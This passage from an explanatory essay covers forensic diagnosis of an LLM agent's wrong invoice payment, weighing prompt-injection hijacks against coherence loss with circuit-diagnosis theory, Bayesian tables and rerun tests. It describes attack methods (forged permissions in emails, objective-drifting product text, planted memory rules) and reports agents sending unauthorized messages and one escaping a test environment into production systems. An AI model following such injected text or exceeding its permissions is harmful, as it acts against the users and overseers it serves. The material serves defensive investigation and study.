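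A restart test carries out the agent's actions, so it needs simulated tools, or at least a gateway that blocks every change to the outside world. Otherwise, 30 restarts of the hijacked invoice agent could send the attacker another 27 payments. A resampling test avoids this problem because nobody carries out the proposed actions.

For restarts in ordinary use, Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of every irreversible action outside the agent. If the restored agent requests the same payment, the system returns the old receipt without paying again. If the amount or the recipient has changed, it blocks the call until someone explicitly approves a new branch. They haven't tested this defence, and it relies on another language model to judge whether two requests mean the same thing.

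Such tools are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory between tasks, found that only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any way to roll back. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several newer systems for safe restarts and concludes that none removes the need to reconcile actions that have already reached outside services. After restarting the invoice agent, someone still has to compare its restored record with the bank's list of payments.

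## Reasoning from test results to a cause

After removing an email, repeating a step and restarting a run, an investigator still has to work out the cause from the results. The results can seem to suggest different causes. For example, the invoice agent's payment might stop when the email is removed and also when the approved list is restored. In the 1980s, researchers who wrote programs to find faults in electronic circuits worked out how to combine evidence like this, including when two parts had failed at once.

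### Conflicts and minimal diagnoses

*Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) uses a circuit with three multipliers and two adders as an example. Adder A1 adds the outputs of multipliers M1 and M2, and adder A2 adds the outputs of M2 and M3. With the inputs in the example, each multiplier should give 6 and each adder 12. A2 gives 12, but A1 gives 10.

A1 gives 10, but it would give 12 if A1, M1 and M2 all worked, so at least one of them is faulty. A set of parts that can't all be working is called a conflict. A2's correct output of 12 leads to a second conflict. If A1 and M1 work, M2 must have given 4 for A1 to give 10. If A2 and M3 also work, A2 should then give 10, but it gives 12. So A1, A2, M1 and M3 can't all be working.

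Reiter (1987) proves in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* that a diagnosis is a minimal set of parts with at least one member in every conflict. "Minimal" means that no part can be left out, so a pair qualifies only if both parts are needed. The circuit has four diagnoses: A1 alone, M1 alone, M2 with A2, and M2 with M3. M2 alone isn't one, because it doesn't appear in the second conflict. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later found that Reiter's procedure for listing diagnoses could miss some, and published a correction.

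For the invoice agent, the "parts" are four assumptions: the summary kept the approved list, the email came from the supplier, the database record was correct, and the model followed its instructions. If all four were true, the agent would have held the invoice. The agent paid it, so the four assumptions form a conflict, meaning at least one is false. At this point, any of them could be.

Reruns can narrow down the possible diagnoses. If restoring the list stops the payment, the assumption that the summary kept the list is a conflict by itself. If removing the email in a separate rerun also stops the payment, the assumption that the email was genuine is also a conflict by itself. The only diagnosis left then contains both the forged email and the missing list.

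Measuring how much each cause contributed is harder. *Causal Agent Replay* describes a failure that requires two bad steps. If one step stays bad while the investigator changes the other, each step looks fully responsible, and their measured effects add up to about twice the real total. If the investigator resamples both steps and they usually come out right, each looks irrelevant. Shapley values, which average over these situations, gave the two steps 0.44 and 0.45 in an artificial example where the correct total was 0.91.

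Crossing causes off a list is safe only if there is just one cause, because a cause that can't explain the results alone may still be part of a combination that does. In Reiter's version of the circuit example, finding that M2's output is 5 eliminates all four diagnoses and produces four new ones, each with three faulty parts. Every new diagnosis contains one of the eliminated ones plus at least one other part.

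*Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to workflows, in which a developer connects model calls and tools in a fixed layout. A language model writes conditions that each step should meet, for example that a travel plan stays within budget, and a program checks the step's output against them. The method treats early steps that violate many conditions as the most suspect. It identified the responsible step 4.8% to 33.1% more accurately than the methods it was compared with. An agent that chooses its own steps has no such layout, and a badly written condition would create a false conflict.

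De Kleer and Williams also assume that no part works at one moment and fails the next. An agent that makes the wrong payment in 27 of 30 repeats of a test breaks that assumption, so an investigator has to reason from probabilities as well as contradictions.

### Choosing the next measurement

De Kleer and Williams give each part of the circuit a 1% chance of being faulty and update the probability of every diagnosis after each measurement. To decide what to measure next, they use entropy, a measure of how much uncertainty remains:

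H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of diagnosis i. The entropy H is 0 when one diagnosis is certain and largest when all are equally likely. For each possible measurement, the program calculates the entropy after each possible result and averages these values, weighted by how likely each result is. It then picks the measurement with the lowest average.

After the two adder readings, A1 and M1 are each about 48% likely to be the faulty component. Measuring M1's output is the best choice because it would be 4 if M1 is faulty and 6 if M1 is working. Measuring M3 would be nearly useless, since it should output 6 under either diagnosis.

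In their example, M1 outputs 6, which raises the probability that A1 alone is faulty to 94%. A technician who stopped there would replace a working adder. The next two measurements show that M2 outputs 4 and M3 outputs 6, which leaves M2 and A2 as the faulty pair with a probability of 97%. A2's output had looked correct because M2's output was 2 too low and A2 added 2 too many.

### A signature table for agents

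A model of correct behaviour is enough to find conflicts, but it leaves out what people know about how things usually fail. *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes* (de Kleer and Williams, 1989) pointed out that diagnosis from such a model treats a light bulb as equally likely to become permanently lit as to burn out. A signature table can add this knowledge.

No study has run all five tests below on all five causes, so this table combines findings from several studies. The influence entries for a hijack come from CausalArmor's experiments, and other entries draw on the compaction and goal-drift studies. The column for random coherence loss is mostly inference.

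| Test | Hijack | Random coherence loss | Lost instruction | Corrupted tool output | Inherited drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of the user's request | Usually low | Low | Low or moderate | Moderate or high | Low |
| Influence of one span | High | Low | Usually low | High | Low |
| Agreement across repeats | Usually high | Low | High | High | Usually high |
| Recurrence after restart | Yes, while the text remains | Seldom the same error | Yes, if the restart comes after compaction | Yes, while the tool returns the same output | Yes, if the inherited history remains |
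| Disappearance when the source is removed | Yes | No single source | Nothing to remove | Yes | Only if all the inherited actions go |

Random coherence loss is the easiest column to recognize, because the repeats scatter. Two pairs of columns are too similar to tell apart reliably.

In test results, a hijack and a corrupted tool output differ only in how much the user's request influences the agent's action, and that difference can disappear. If an attacker changes only the account number on a payment the user wanted, the request may influence the action as much as it does in an honest payment. To tell the two causes apart, the investigator has to find out who wrote the text the agent acted on.

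A lost instruction and inherited drift also look alike, since in both cases the agent keeps making the same mistake and no single document explains it. Restoring the instruction should stop the failure if losing it was the cause, and replacing the inherited actions should stop it if the cause was inherited drift. A model's good record of obeying its system prompt doesn't rule out drift. Menon and colleagues found that how well models followed higher-ranked instructions poorly predicted whether they resisted drift.

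### The invoice payment, test by test

Suppose the investigator finds that the user's request had little influence on the payment and the supplier's email had a lot. The agent pays the same account in 27 of 30 repeats. The payment recurs after a restart from just before step 140, but not if the email is missing. The email may be forged, or it may be genuine and the email tool garbled the account number.

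The investigator first needs a starting probability for each cause, preferably from the company's own records of wrong payments. A benchmark is a bad source because its designers decide how many attacks it contains. In real deployments, most runs are free of attacks, according to Kim and colleagues. Pakhomov and Nijkamp give an example of how benchmark design affects results from ActBench, a set of 24,000 agent trajectories. Responses from services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but this mostly reflects the benchmark's design, since 84.6% of the labelled test cases delivered their attacks that way. The figure is therefore weak evidence that service responses are an especially dangerous route.

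The numbers in this table are invented. Each of the last five columns gives the probability of the investigator's result if that column's cause is the true one.

| Cause | Starting probability | Request has little influence | Email has strong influence | Repeats agree | Payment recurs after restart | Payment stops without the email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
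| Random coherence loss | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Lost instruction | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Corrupted tool output | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Inherited drift | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Unknown | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

To compare two causes, the investigator multiplies their starting odds by a likelihood ratio for each test, which is the probability of the result under one cause divided by its probability under the other. The odds of a hijack against a lost instruction start at 0.10/0.30, or about 0.33. The request test has a ratio of 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, which raises the odds to 0.44. The email's influence has a ratio of 4.5, which raises them to 2. The agreement across repeats is slightly more likely after a lost instruction, so it lowers them to about 1.8.

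Doing the same for every cause gives these probabilities:

| Cause | Start | After the request test | After the email test | After the repeats | After multiplying in all five results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack | 10% | 13% | 30% | 32% | 43% |
| Random coherence loss | 15% | 20% | 5% | 1% | under 1% |
| Lost instruction | 30% | 29% | 15% | 18% | 5% |
| Corrupted tool output | 20% | 13% | 30% | 36% | 48% |
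| Inherited drift | 10% | 13% | 3% | 4% | 1% |
| Unknown | 15% | 12% | 16% | 10% | 4% |

The last column overstates the odds of a hijack against a lost instruction. It puts them at 9 to 1, but most of the increase from 1.8 to 1 comes from counting the same evidence twice. Measuring the email's influence is nearly the same experiment as checking whether the payment stops without the email, and restarting just before the payment gives the agent the same context as repeating the step. A result that was already certain given the earlier results has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the odds. The column after the repeats is therefore more accurate. It gives a 68% chance that the email drove the payment, whether forged or garbled, compared with 90% in the last column.

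Restored copies of a run can agree with one another because they all share the same restoration error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools failed at random, restored each one several times, and continued with a fixed program in place of a model. Copies of the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state didn't include the position of the random number generator, so every copy received the same wrong sequence of tool failures. Comparing the copies with the original run exposed the error, but checking only the final score would have missed it.

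The result depends on the probabilities in the table. The ratio of 4.5 assumes that one document rarely has a strong influence when there is no attack. Ahad and colleagues rebuilt CausalArmor's rule, and their version flagged a document in 18 of 26 ordinary decisions. If it did so equally often after a lost instruction, the ratio would be about 1.3, and the odds after three tests would be about 1 to 2 against a hijack.

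### The next test, and causes that act together

After three tests, a hijack and a corrupted tool output are still almost equally likely. The investigator could restore the approved list, or call the supplier on a number already on file and ask whether it sent the email. Suppose the supplier would deny sending the email with probability 0.95 if it was forged and 0.05 under any other known cause. Suppose also that restoring the list would stop the payment with probability 0.9 if the list was lost and 0.1 under any other known cause.

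The entropy at this point is 2.06 bits. On average, the call would reduce it to 1.46 bits, and restoring the list would reduce it to 1.72. De Kleer and Williams assume that all measurements take the same effort, but here the call is more informative and also takes less effort. If the supplier denies sending the email, the probability of a hijack rises to 79%.

That calculation assumes that only one cause is present, so a combination of causes would need its own row. De Kleer and Williams calculate the starting probability of a combination by multiplying the probabilities of the individual failures, assuming that they are independent. In their 1989 paper, they call this assumption "sometimes unfounded".

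Two problems that arise independently can still occur together often in failed runs. Suppose the summary drops the approved list in 1% of runs, whether or not there is a forged email. Suppose also that the agent obeys a forged email 2% of the time with the list and 90% of the time without it. Then the list is missing in 1% of the runs with a forged email, but in 31% of those where the agent obeys the email. An investigator who has confirmed the forgery should therefore still restore the list in a rerun.

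### Leaving room for an unknown cause

The unknown row comes from de Kleer and Williams's 1989 program, which gives every part an unknown mode. They say that earlier programs either started making useless measurements or gave up when faced with a fault nobody had foreseen. The unknown mode makes no predictions, so the evidence can never contradict it. The program therefore treats every possible result as equally likely under that mode, which is why the row has 0.5 for each two-way test.

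For the invoice agent, the row for unknown causes covers possibilities such as poisoned memory or a habit the model picked up in training. Leaving it out would raise the probability of a hijack after the phone call from 79% to 91% without any new evidence. If the results fit none of the known causes, the probability of an unknown cause rises quickly. Three independent results that each have a probability of only 0.1 under every known cause would raise it from 15% to 96%. The investigator should then look for an explanation outside the table instead of picking the least bad one in it.

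### When to stop collecting evidence

Thirty repeats are often more than an investigator needs. A standard alternative is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It adds up the evidence after each observation and stops once the total is large enough. To tell a directed failure from a random one, the running total after n repeats is

Lₙ = Σ ln [P(xᵢ | directed) / P(xᵢ | random)]

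where xᵢ records whether repeat i makes the same payment as the original run. The investigator continues as long as

ln(β / (1 − α)) < Lₙ < ln((1 − β) / α)

α is the accepted chance of mistaking a random failure for a directed one, and β is the chance of the opposite mistake. Both are approximate.

Suppose a repeat matches the original payment 90% of the time in a directed failure and 20% of the time in a random one. Each match then adds 1.50 to the total, and each mismatch subtracts 2.08. If the investigator accepts a 5% chance of each mistake, the limits are ±2.94, and two matches in a row are enough to stop. At 1%, the limits are ±4.60, and at least four matches are needed to reach the upper one.

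The rule depends on those assumed percentages. If a hijacked agent made the payment in only 16 of 30 repeats, the total would fall by an average of 0.17 per repeat, towards the wrong conclusion that the failure is random. Counting how many different wrong actions the agent takes would help catch this mistake.

During a live run, a monitor can get new evidence only by letting the agent act again. The oilfield classifier identified attacks much more reliably six hours after its alarm, but an invoice agent could make many more payments in that time. The monitor can prevent those payments by pausing the agent first and leaving the diagnosis to reruns in a simulation.

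### Asking a model to name the cause

A quicker option is to give the log to a language model and ask what went wrong. Asking several times doesn't necessarily help. Raj and colleagues tested this on 148 agent logs. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.482 for naming and locating errors in a single attempt, but only 0.430 when they took a majority vote of four attempts. GPT-5.5 fell from 0.429 to 0.383. A panel of four different models scored 0.431. Repeated readings of one log can all miss the same errors, as the overlapping tests did for the invoice agent.

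Models can also overlook causes outside the agent. Raj and colleagues tested how well Opus 4.8 recognized failures caused by a defect in the benchmark, such as a service that had stopped working. It found only 5% of them on its first reading and 50% when prompted to keep searching. It raised no false alarms in either case.

In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat a language model's explanation of a failure as a hypothesis and test it. They studied systems in which one agent, the orchestrator, plans the work and instructs the others. DoVer splits the log of a failed run wherever the orchestrator made a new plan. For each part, the model suggests what went wrong and proposes a correction to the plan or to an instruction. DoVer then restores the run to the point where the correction applies, makes the change and lets the agents continue, three times for each hypothesis.

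A hypothesis counts as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents carried out the correction in at least two reruns but made little or no progress. If they made clear progress but succeeded in fewer than two reruns, the hypothesis is partially validated. Any other result is inconclusive.

| Tasks | Hypotheses tested | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
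|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |

The reruns fully validated 49 hypotheses and refuted 46. In one refuted case, GPT-4o, which generated the hypotheses, blamed an agent for failing to find a data file that the agent had already opened. Telling the agent to open the file again changed nothing. A current model would probably guess better, but the result shows that a wrong explanation can look plausible.

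Slightly more than half of the hypotheses were inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't carry out the correction. For example, DoVer told one agent to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent had no tool for that. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

Human labels can be unreliable too. The researchers reviewed 29 failed runs from the Who&When collection and found the label for the decisive step uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. GPT-5 agreed with the label 53% of the time when it was clear and 7% when it was uncertain. A low score on this test therefore partly reflects uncertainty in the labels.

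A successful rerun shows that a correction works, but it doesn't necessarily identify the cause. Suppose DoVer gave the invoice agent the approved list and told it to pay only those accounts. That would probably stop the payment whether the forged email or the bad summary had caused it, so the rerun couldn't distinguish between them. DoVer's verdicts also don't account for how often an unedited rerun would succeed. If unedited reruns succeeded 30% of the time, a useless correction would still succeed in at least two of three reruns about 22% of the time.

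*CausalFlow* (2026) describes a more lenient rule, which holds a step responsible if any one of several proposed replacements turns the failure into a success. With five proposals and a 10% chance that each rerun succeeds by luck, a step that didn't cause the failure would be blamed 41% of the time. Rerunning the unedited step equally often would show whether the task sometimes succeeds without any change.

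*SIRCA* (2026) describes a method that doesn't rerun the agent. It starts from a user's complaint, traces possible causes back through the log, and uses a language model to judge whether each proposed repair would have worked. On the two parts of Who&When, its accuracy in locating the cause was 37% and 14% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best earlier method tested. It costs less than rerunning the agent and can't repeat any harm, but it still relies on a model's judgment of what would have happened.

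Records of an intrusion are sometimes the best evidence available, because nobody can safely rerun a real one. Raj and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators recovered more than 70,000 messages and files and had to review them repeatedly, each time finding evidence they had missed before.

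## Cases in which the two failures look alike

A signature table helps only when each cause leaves its usual signs. Some attacks work too slowly to produce a sudden change in behaviour, and some harmless documents influence an agent as strongly as a forged email. An attacker can also attack an agent that is already losing coherence. In these cases the tests described so far can point to the wrong cause, and the investigator needs evidence from outside the run.

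### Slow attacks

Arike and colleagues found that persuasive messages could gradually pull a trading agent away from its goal. In *AgentLAB*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned that weakness into an attack they call objective drifting. Their target is a shopping agent whose system prompt tells it to prefer cheaper products that meet the user's needs. The attacker can't change the prompt but controls text in product descriptions and search results, and uses that text to promote quality, premium features or a brand.

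One language model plans the attack, another writes the product text, and a third judges whether the agent's objective has changed. The attacker gets at most 15 turns. The product text might claim that the user has new preferences, cite a company purchasing policy, or redescribe the task as a search for the best quality. Jiang and colleagues measure drift by comparing the agent's purchases with those in a clean run on average price and a frugality score.

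The table shows how often the attack succeeded, in percent:

| Agent's model | No defence | User's request repeated each round | Injection detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 92.2 | 69.0 | 25.3 |
| Llama-3.1 | 67.4 | 37.9 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 51.7 | 13.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.7 | 31.0 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8 | 10.3 | 15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.3 | 0 | 5.3 |

A slow attack spread across several product descriptions may cause no abrupt change after any one of them. Deleting one description at a time may also reveal little, because the others still steer the agent towards the same goal. The investigator would then see the agent move steadily towards a wrong goal with no single text responsible, as in inherited drift.

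Restoring the instruction can mislead too. Repeating the user's request cut the attack's success on GPT-5.1 from 73.7% to 31.0%, so an investigator who restates the goal and sees the agent recover could conclude that it had simply forgotten. (All six figures in that column are consistent with a test set of only 29 cases, so they are rough.)

The detector cut the injections' success rate on GPT-5.1 to 7.8%, which casts some doubt on Jiang and colleagues' description of the individual injections as benign-looking in isolation. Some of the planted text openly contradicted the rule about low prices, which is easier to spot than a hint about quality. The detector made no difference on Gemini and Claude, perhaps because only the subtler texts had worked on them.

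To look for a slow attack, an investigator can remove all of one seller's text at once and rerun the agent. If the agent goes back to choosing cheap products, that seller's text probably caused the drift. The investigator will find it harder to establish whether the seller meant to manipulate an agent or was just advertising.

### A long context and an attack together

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar et al., 2025) measured how a long context affects an agent's ability and its refusals. The study used AgentHarm, a set of harmful requests and harmless counterparts for tool-using agents, in the versions with the most detailed instructions. It added padding of up to 200,000 tokens, which was random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia articles related to the task, or descriptions of other tasks.

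At 100,000 tokens, some models' performance had already fallen by more than half. Grok 4 Fast accepts 2 million tokens, but it got much worse between 50,000 and 100,000 and completed none of the harmless tasks at 200,000. GPT-4.1-nano fell from about 80% on harmless tasks to 40%, while DeepSeek-V3.1 lost only 10 percentage points. Padding placed after the task hurt performance more than padding placed before it, perhaps because it separated the instructions from the work.

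GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40% at 200,000 tokens, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%. Grok's final rate is unclear because the paper's abstract gives it as about 10%, but the results section gives it as half the original rate. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout.

These shifts make whether an agent refuses poor evidence of whether it was hijacked or lost coherence. If an agent that normally refuses suspicious payments makes one late in a run, the cause could be a persuasive email or the long context. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals.

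The harmful requests in the study came from the user, so it doesn't show that a degraded agent is easier to hijack. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast refused less often but could hardly finish anything, so fewer refusals don't guarantee success for an attacker.

Losing coherence may make an agent easier to hijack. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) lists three ways a model can wrongly follow a lower-ranking instruction over a higher-ranking one: it can miss the higher-ranking instruction, misjudge which has priority, or reason correctly and then respond wrongly. A long run could make the first more common. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports in its title that prohibitions fade while positive duties last. The invoice agent's protection against a forged email is a prohibition, so it could fade too.

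The closest thing to a direct test uses documents instead of agents. For *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in long papers, résumés, code changes and email threads. They report that attacks on an undefended Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 28 to 67% for what they describe as the same attack on three short-context benchmarks. But 98% matches their average for a stronger attack, in which the planted text poses as an authority such as a conference committee. The attack used on the short benchmarks succeeded on average about 65% of the time on long documents, roughly the same as on two of those three benchmarks.

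Liu and colleagues found in controlled tests that adding harmless text had an effect, though they can't yet explain it. *MINE* (2026) describes a cleaner way to isolate the effect of length, using 694 pairs of texts. Each pair has a short sample and an expanded version of about 4,000 words, both containing the same test. Neither study tested an agent that had worked through a long run before the attack.

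*AgentCanary* (2026), which tests working agents, reports that hiding an injection in harmless context makes it harder to notice but often weaker. A longer history can help an agent recognize an improper request. In one experiment in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, a user let the agent handle one kind of request from a colleague, who later asked for something outside that permission. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied 29.9% of the time when the improper request came at the start of the conversation and 7.0% when it followed a history of legitimate requests. For GPT-5.4, the rate fell from 36.2% to 24.5%.

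Researchers don't yet know whether losing coherence makes an agent easier to hijack. They could test this by letting an agent work until it measurably loses track of its task, then planting the same hijacking text in that run and in a fresh one.

For now, an investigator shouldn't rely on an injection detector to decide whether a late failure was a hijacking or a loss of coherence. Of the nine detectors that Liu and colleagues tested on synthetic documents, two flagged every harmless document and two others missed every attack.

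### Strong influence without an attacker

A corrupted database record, an outdated invoice or an ordinary request from a colleague can influence an action as strongly as a forged email. An ablation test can identify the source of an action, but not what the person who wrote the text intended.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* describes 4,200 pairs of emails that differ in one clause. One version falsely claims that company policy has authorized the user's assistant to reply, while the other only mentions that an automated reply would be fine. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B replied without authorization to 54.0% of the emails with the false claim and 49.8% of the harmless ones.

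Another experiment involved no deception. A colleague forwarded an email from an outside contact and asked the agent to do an internal task, which the user had authorized, and to reply to the contact, which the user hadn't approved. GPT-5.2 wrote to the contact in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped doing so, and GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12%. In a trajectory, these failures would look much like injections, because the agent sends an unauthorized message after reading a request in an email.

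The same paper includes a proof that an agent can't always tell a legitimate request from an attack. Suppose an email claims that a department head has approved a refund, and the agent has no way to check. The claim may be true, or an attacker may have invented it. The agent receives the same information in both cases, so it must pay with the same probability, p. If the claim is false, the agent carries out the attack with probability p. If it is true, the agent blocks a legitimate refund with probability 1 − p. The two error rates add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other.

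An investigator with only the same information faces the same limit. But the proof doesn't establish how often such pairs of worlds exist, because that depends on what the agent can verify. In this case, a call to the department head would distinguish the two worlds.

Some monitors use rules to decide which instructions are acceptable. One rule in *AgentWatcher* (2026) treats content from the source named in the user's task as benign. If the user asks the agent to read Alice's email, instructions identified as coming from that email don't count as an injection. The rule prevents false alarms about genuine requests, but it could also clear the forged email if the agent's task was to read the supplier's mail.

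Memory files can also make the two failures look alike. *Bad Memory* (2026) describes tests that plant a harmful instruction in the same trusted file that had held a harmless rule about licence comments. Another planted entry tells the agent to promote a brand, which a user might really want. The investigator has to find out who saved the entry, because its location and wording don't show that.

### Changes in expected behaviour

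A residual can be misleading if its reference is wrong. If the supplier really does change banks and finance staff add the new account to the approved list on Monday, a monitor that still has Friday's copy will flag a correct payment. The list's change history would show that the agent acted correctly, as long as the attacker can't edit that history.

The agent's filters, prompts, tool definitions and retrieval systems also change, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends including injection tests in the automated checks that developers run on new versions. Dubey found that a new model can set off a monitor even when nothing is wrong. If many unrelated tasks start to go wrong on the day of an update, the update is a more likely cause than an attacker.

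An update can also spoil the investigation, because if the provider has replaced the model since the payment, 30 repeats of step 140 test a different agent. The company should save the versions of the model, prompt and tools with each trajectory, and the investigator should rerun the step on those versions if they are still available. The shopping experiment needs similar care, because average prices would rise without any attack if the shop raised its prices.

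Plans can legitimately change during a run, for example when an approval arrives or expires, and attackers can fake such changes. In another test in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, a language model repeatedly rewrote emails to make an assistant send a message that its user hadn't authorized. It succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 96.7% of cases, while the original emails worked in under 1%. Its most common method was to invent an earlier message from the user. One variant dated the invented message after a real restriction, so that the message appeared to replace the restriction.

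In one case, the agent recognized an email as an injection, but when the email was rewritten to include a forged permission, the agent described that permission as something the user had "explicitly stated". The agent's account of who changed the plan is therefore unreliable. The system that stores the user's real messages, or the user, is a better source.

### Attacks that resemble ordinary mistakes

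An attacker who knows how agents usually fail could try to cause a failure of that kind. A single wrong payment for a normal amount, for example, could look like an ordinary mistake. In control systems, an attack can imitate a fault exactly only if both can affect the controlled system in the same way. No comparable result limits which failures an attacker can imitate in an agent.

*Taming OpenClaw* describes an attack that could be mistaken for a malfunction. The attacker plants a false policy rule in the agent's memory, and in later sessions the agent refuses harmless requests. A long context can also make an agent refuse more often. The investigator can tell the two apart by starting a new session with an empty context and the same memory. The planted rule would still cause refusals, but refusals caused by the long context should stop.

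An attacker can also keep the damage close to the size of normal errors. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, tested this on a program that tracks electricity demand in Germany. A language model explains the program's actions to the operators, but the program itself isn't a language model. For ten steps, they shifted the demand readings by 600 megawatts, about 1.5 times the program's usual error, and its estimate drifted by up to 490 megawatts. Three language models each produced ten explanations, and none of the 30 flagged anything unusual.

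Raval and colleagues tested only one size of shift and didn't compare the explanations with a simple statistical detector, so the change may have been too small for any method to detect. Their prompt also told the models to focus on practical implications and not the maths. Even so, the explanations read well while describing false data, which is a reason not to treat a sensible explanation as proof that an agent's inputs were sound. The reasoning that agents write is also becoming a less dependable signal. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

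Comparing several incidents can help when a single one is ambiguous. Suppose ordinary slips send payments to any of 50 old accounts with equal probability. Three independent slips would all go to the same account only once in 2,500 times. A hijacker could cause this pattern, but so could a stale database record, so the investigator still has to find out who owns the account and how its number got into the record. If an attacker only wants to disrupt the company, there may be no one who gains from the payments.

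### Records of origin

A record of origin shows who wrote a piece of text, when it entered the agent's context and which other agents read it. These facts can separate causes that produce the same test results. For the invoice agent, they might look like this:

| Evidence | Forged email | Bad summary | Corrupted record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the text | An outsider posing as the supplier | The program that compacted the context | A company system or its staff |
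| What changed, and when | A new account number arrived with the email | The approved list disappeared at compaction | A wrong number arrived with the database lookup |
| Other agents that read the text | Some may make the same payment | Affected only if they received the same summary | Likely to make the same payment |

*AgentSys* (2026) points out that attackers can spread planted instructions across many web pages and compromise several agents at once. It is therefore worth checking whether other agents fail after reading the same text. If healthy agents also fail, the text is probably responsible, though it may contain an honest mistake rather than an attack. If only one agent fails, its own condition probably contributed, but the text may still contain an injection, since an injection may work on one agent and fail on another.

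The record should cover individual values as well as whole documents. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a reviewing model that receives, for each argument of a high-risk tool call, the name of the tool that produced it and an excerpt from that tool's output. The reviewer's instructions warn that an agent may follow an instruction it has read and then claim that the value came from the user. The program running the agent should keep the record, because the agent's own labels could repeat the attacker's account.

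When a program rebuilds an agent's context, it can easily drop the record of where each piece of text came from. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes how this step can give an attacker's text the role of a user or system message. After a compaction, for example, the invoice agent's summary might list the new account number among the user's instructions, and an investigator who started from the summary would blame the user.

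*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* also mentions signed prompts as a way to record where text came from. A valid digital signature shows that someone holding a particular key signed the text and that nobody has changed it since. If the supplier normally signs its emails, a missing or invalid signature would expose an outsider posing as the supplier. An attacker who had stolen the supplier's key could still produce a valid signature, and a valid signature can't show that a signed account number is correct.

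### Combining logs with physical measurements

Power engineers have tried a similar use of records. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* argues that physical measurements alone are a poor guide to whether a fault or a cyberattack caused a problem in a network of small energy sources, such as rooftop solar panels and household batteries. Methods based on physical laws struggle with noisy signals, and methods that learn from past incidents have few examples because serious failures are rare. Companies therefore have analysts combine the measurements with software records by hand, which is slow.

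*Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* describes a way to automate part of that work. A tool starts from the program variable that holds the suspicious measurement and traces it backwards to find where the value came from and forwards to find which commands it affected. The analyst then compares the value in the field device, the network packet and the application's log, and checks it against a history of normal values.

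The researchers constructed five cases. In the first, all three copies of a reading were 1,972,301.79, far from the normal range, and the analyst correctly diagnosed a fault. In the second, the field device recorded 1,156,739.53, but the packet and the log both had 1,430,307.59. Someone had changed the value in transit, and the analyst correctly diagnosed an attack. In the third and fourth, the three copies agreed but a later value inside the program was wrong, which pointed to an attack on the program's memory.

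In the fifth case, the equipment had a real fault and again gave a reading of 1,972,301.79, but an attacker lowered the value in the packet by about 4%. The method identifies a fault only when the three copies agree, so the altered packet hid the fault. The analyst diagnosed a false data attack, although the correct answer was a system fault.

That diagnosis was wrong about the cause of the failure, but there was an attacker. The field reading was still abnormal on its own, so checking it separately from the agreement between copies would have shown evidence of both a fault and tampering. Five constructed cases can't show how often the method would be right in practice, and the researchers leave a larger test to future work.

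The same comparison would work for some of the invoice agent's failures. If the number in the supplier database differs from the one the tool returned, something changed it in between. The forged email would pass this check, because the attacker wrote the wrong number at the start and every later copy matches it. The fifth case also has a close parallel. The agent ignores a planted instruction but pays the wrong account because it has lost the approved list, and the investigator blames the attacker.

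## What each wrong diagnosis costs

A company that misdiagnoses the invoice agent's payment might mistake a hijack for coherence loss and put a compromised agent back to work, or mistake coherence loss for a hijack and spend days looking for an attacker who doesn't exist.

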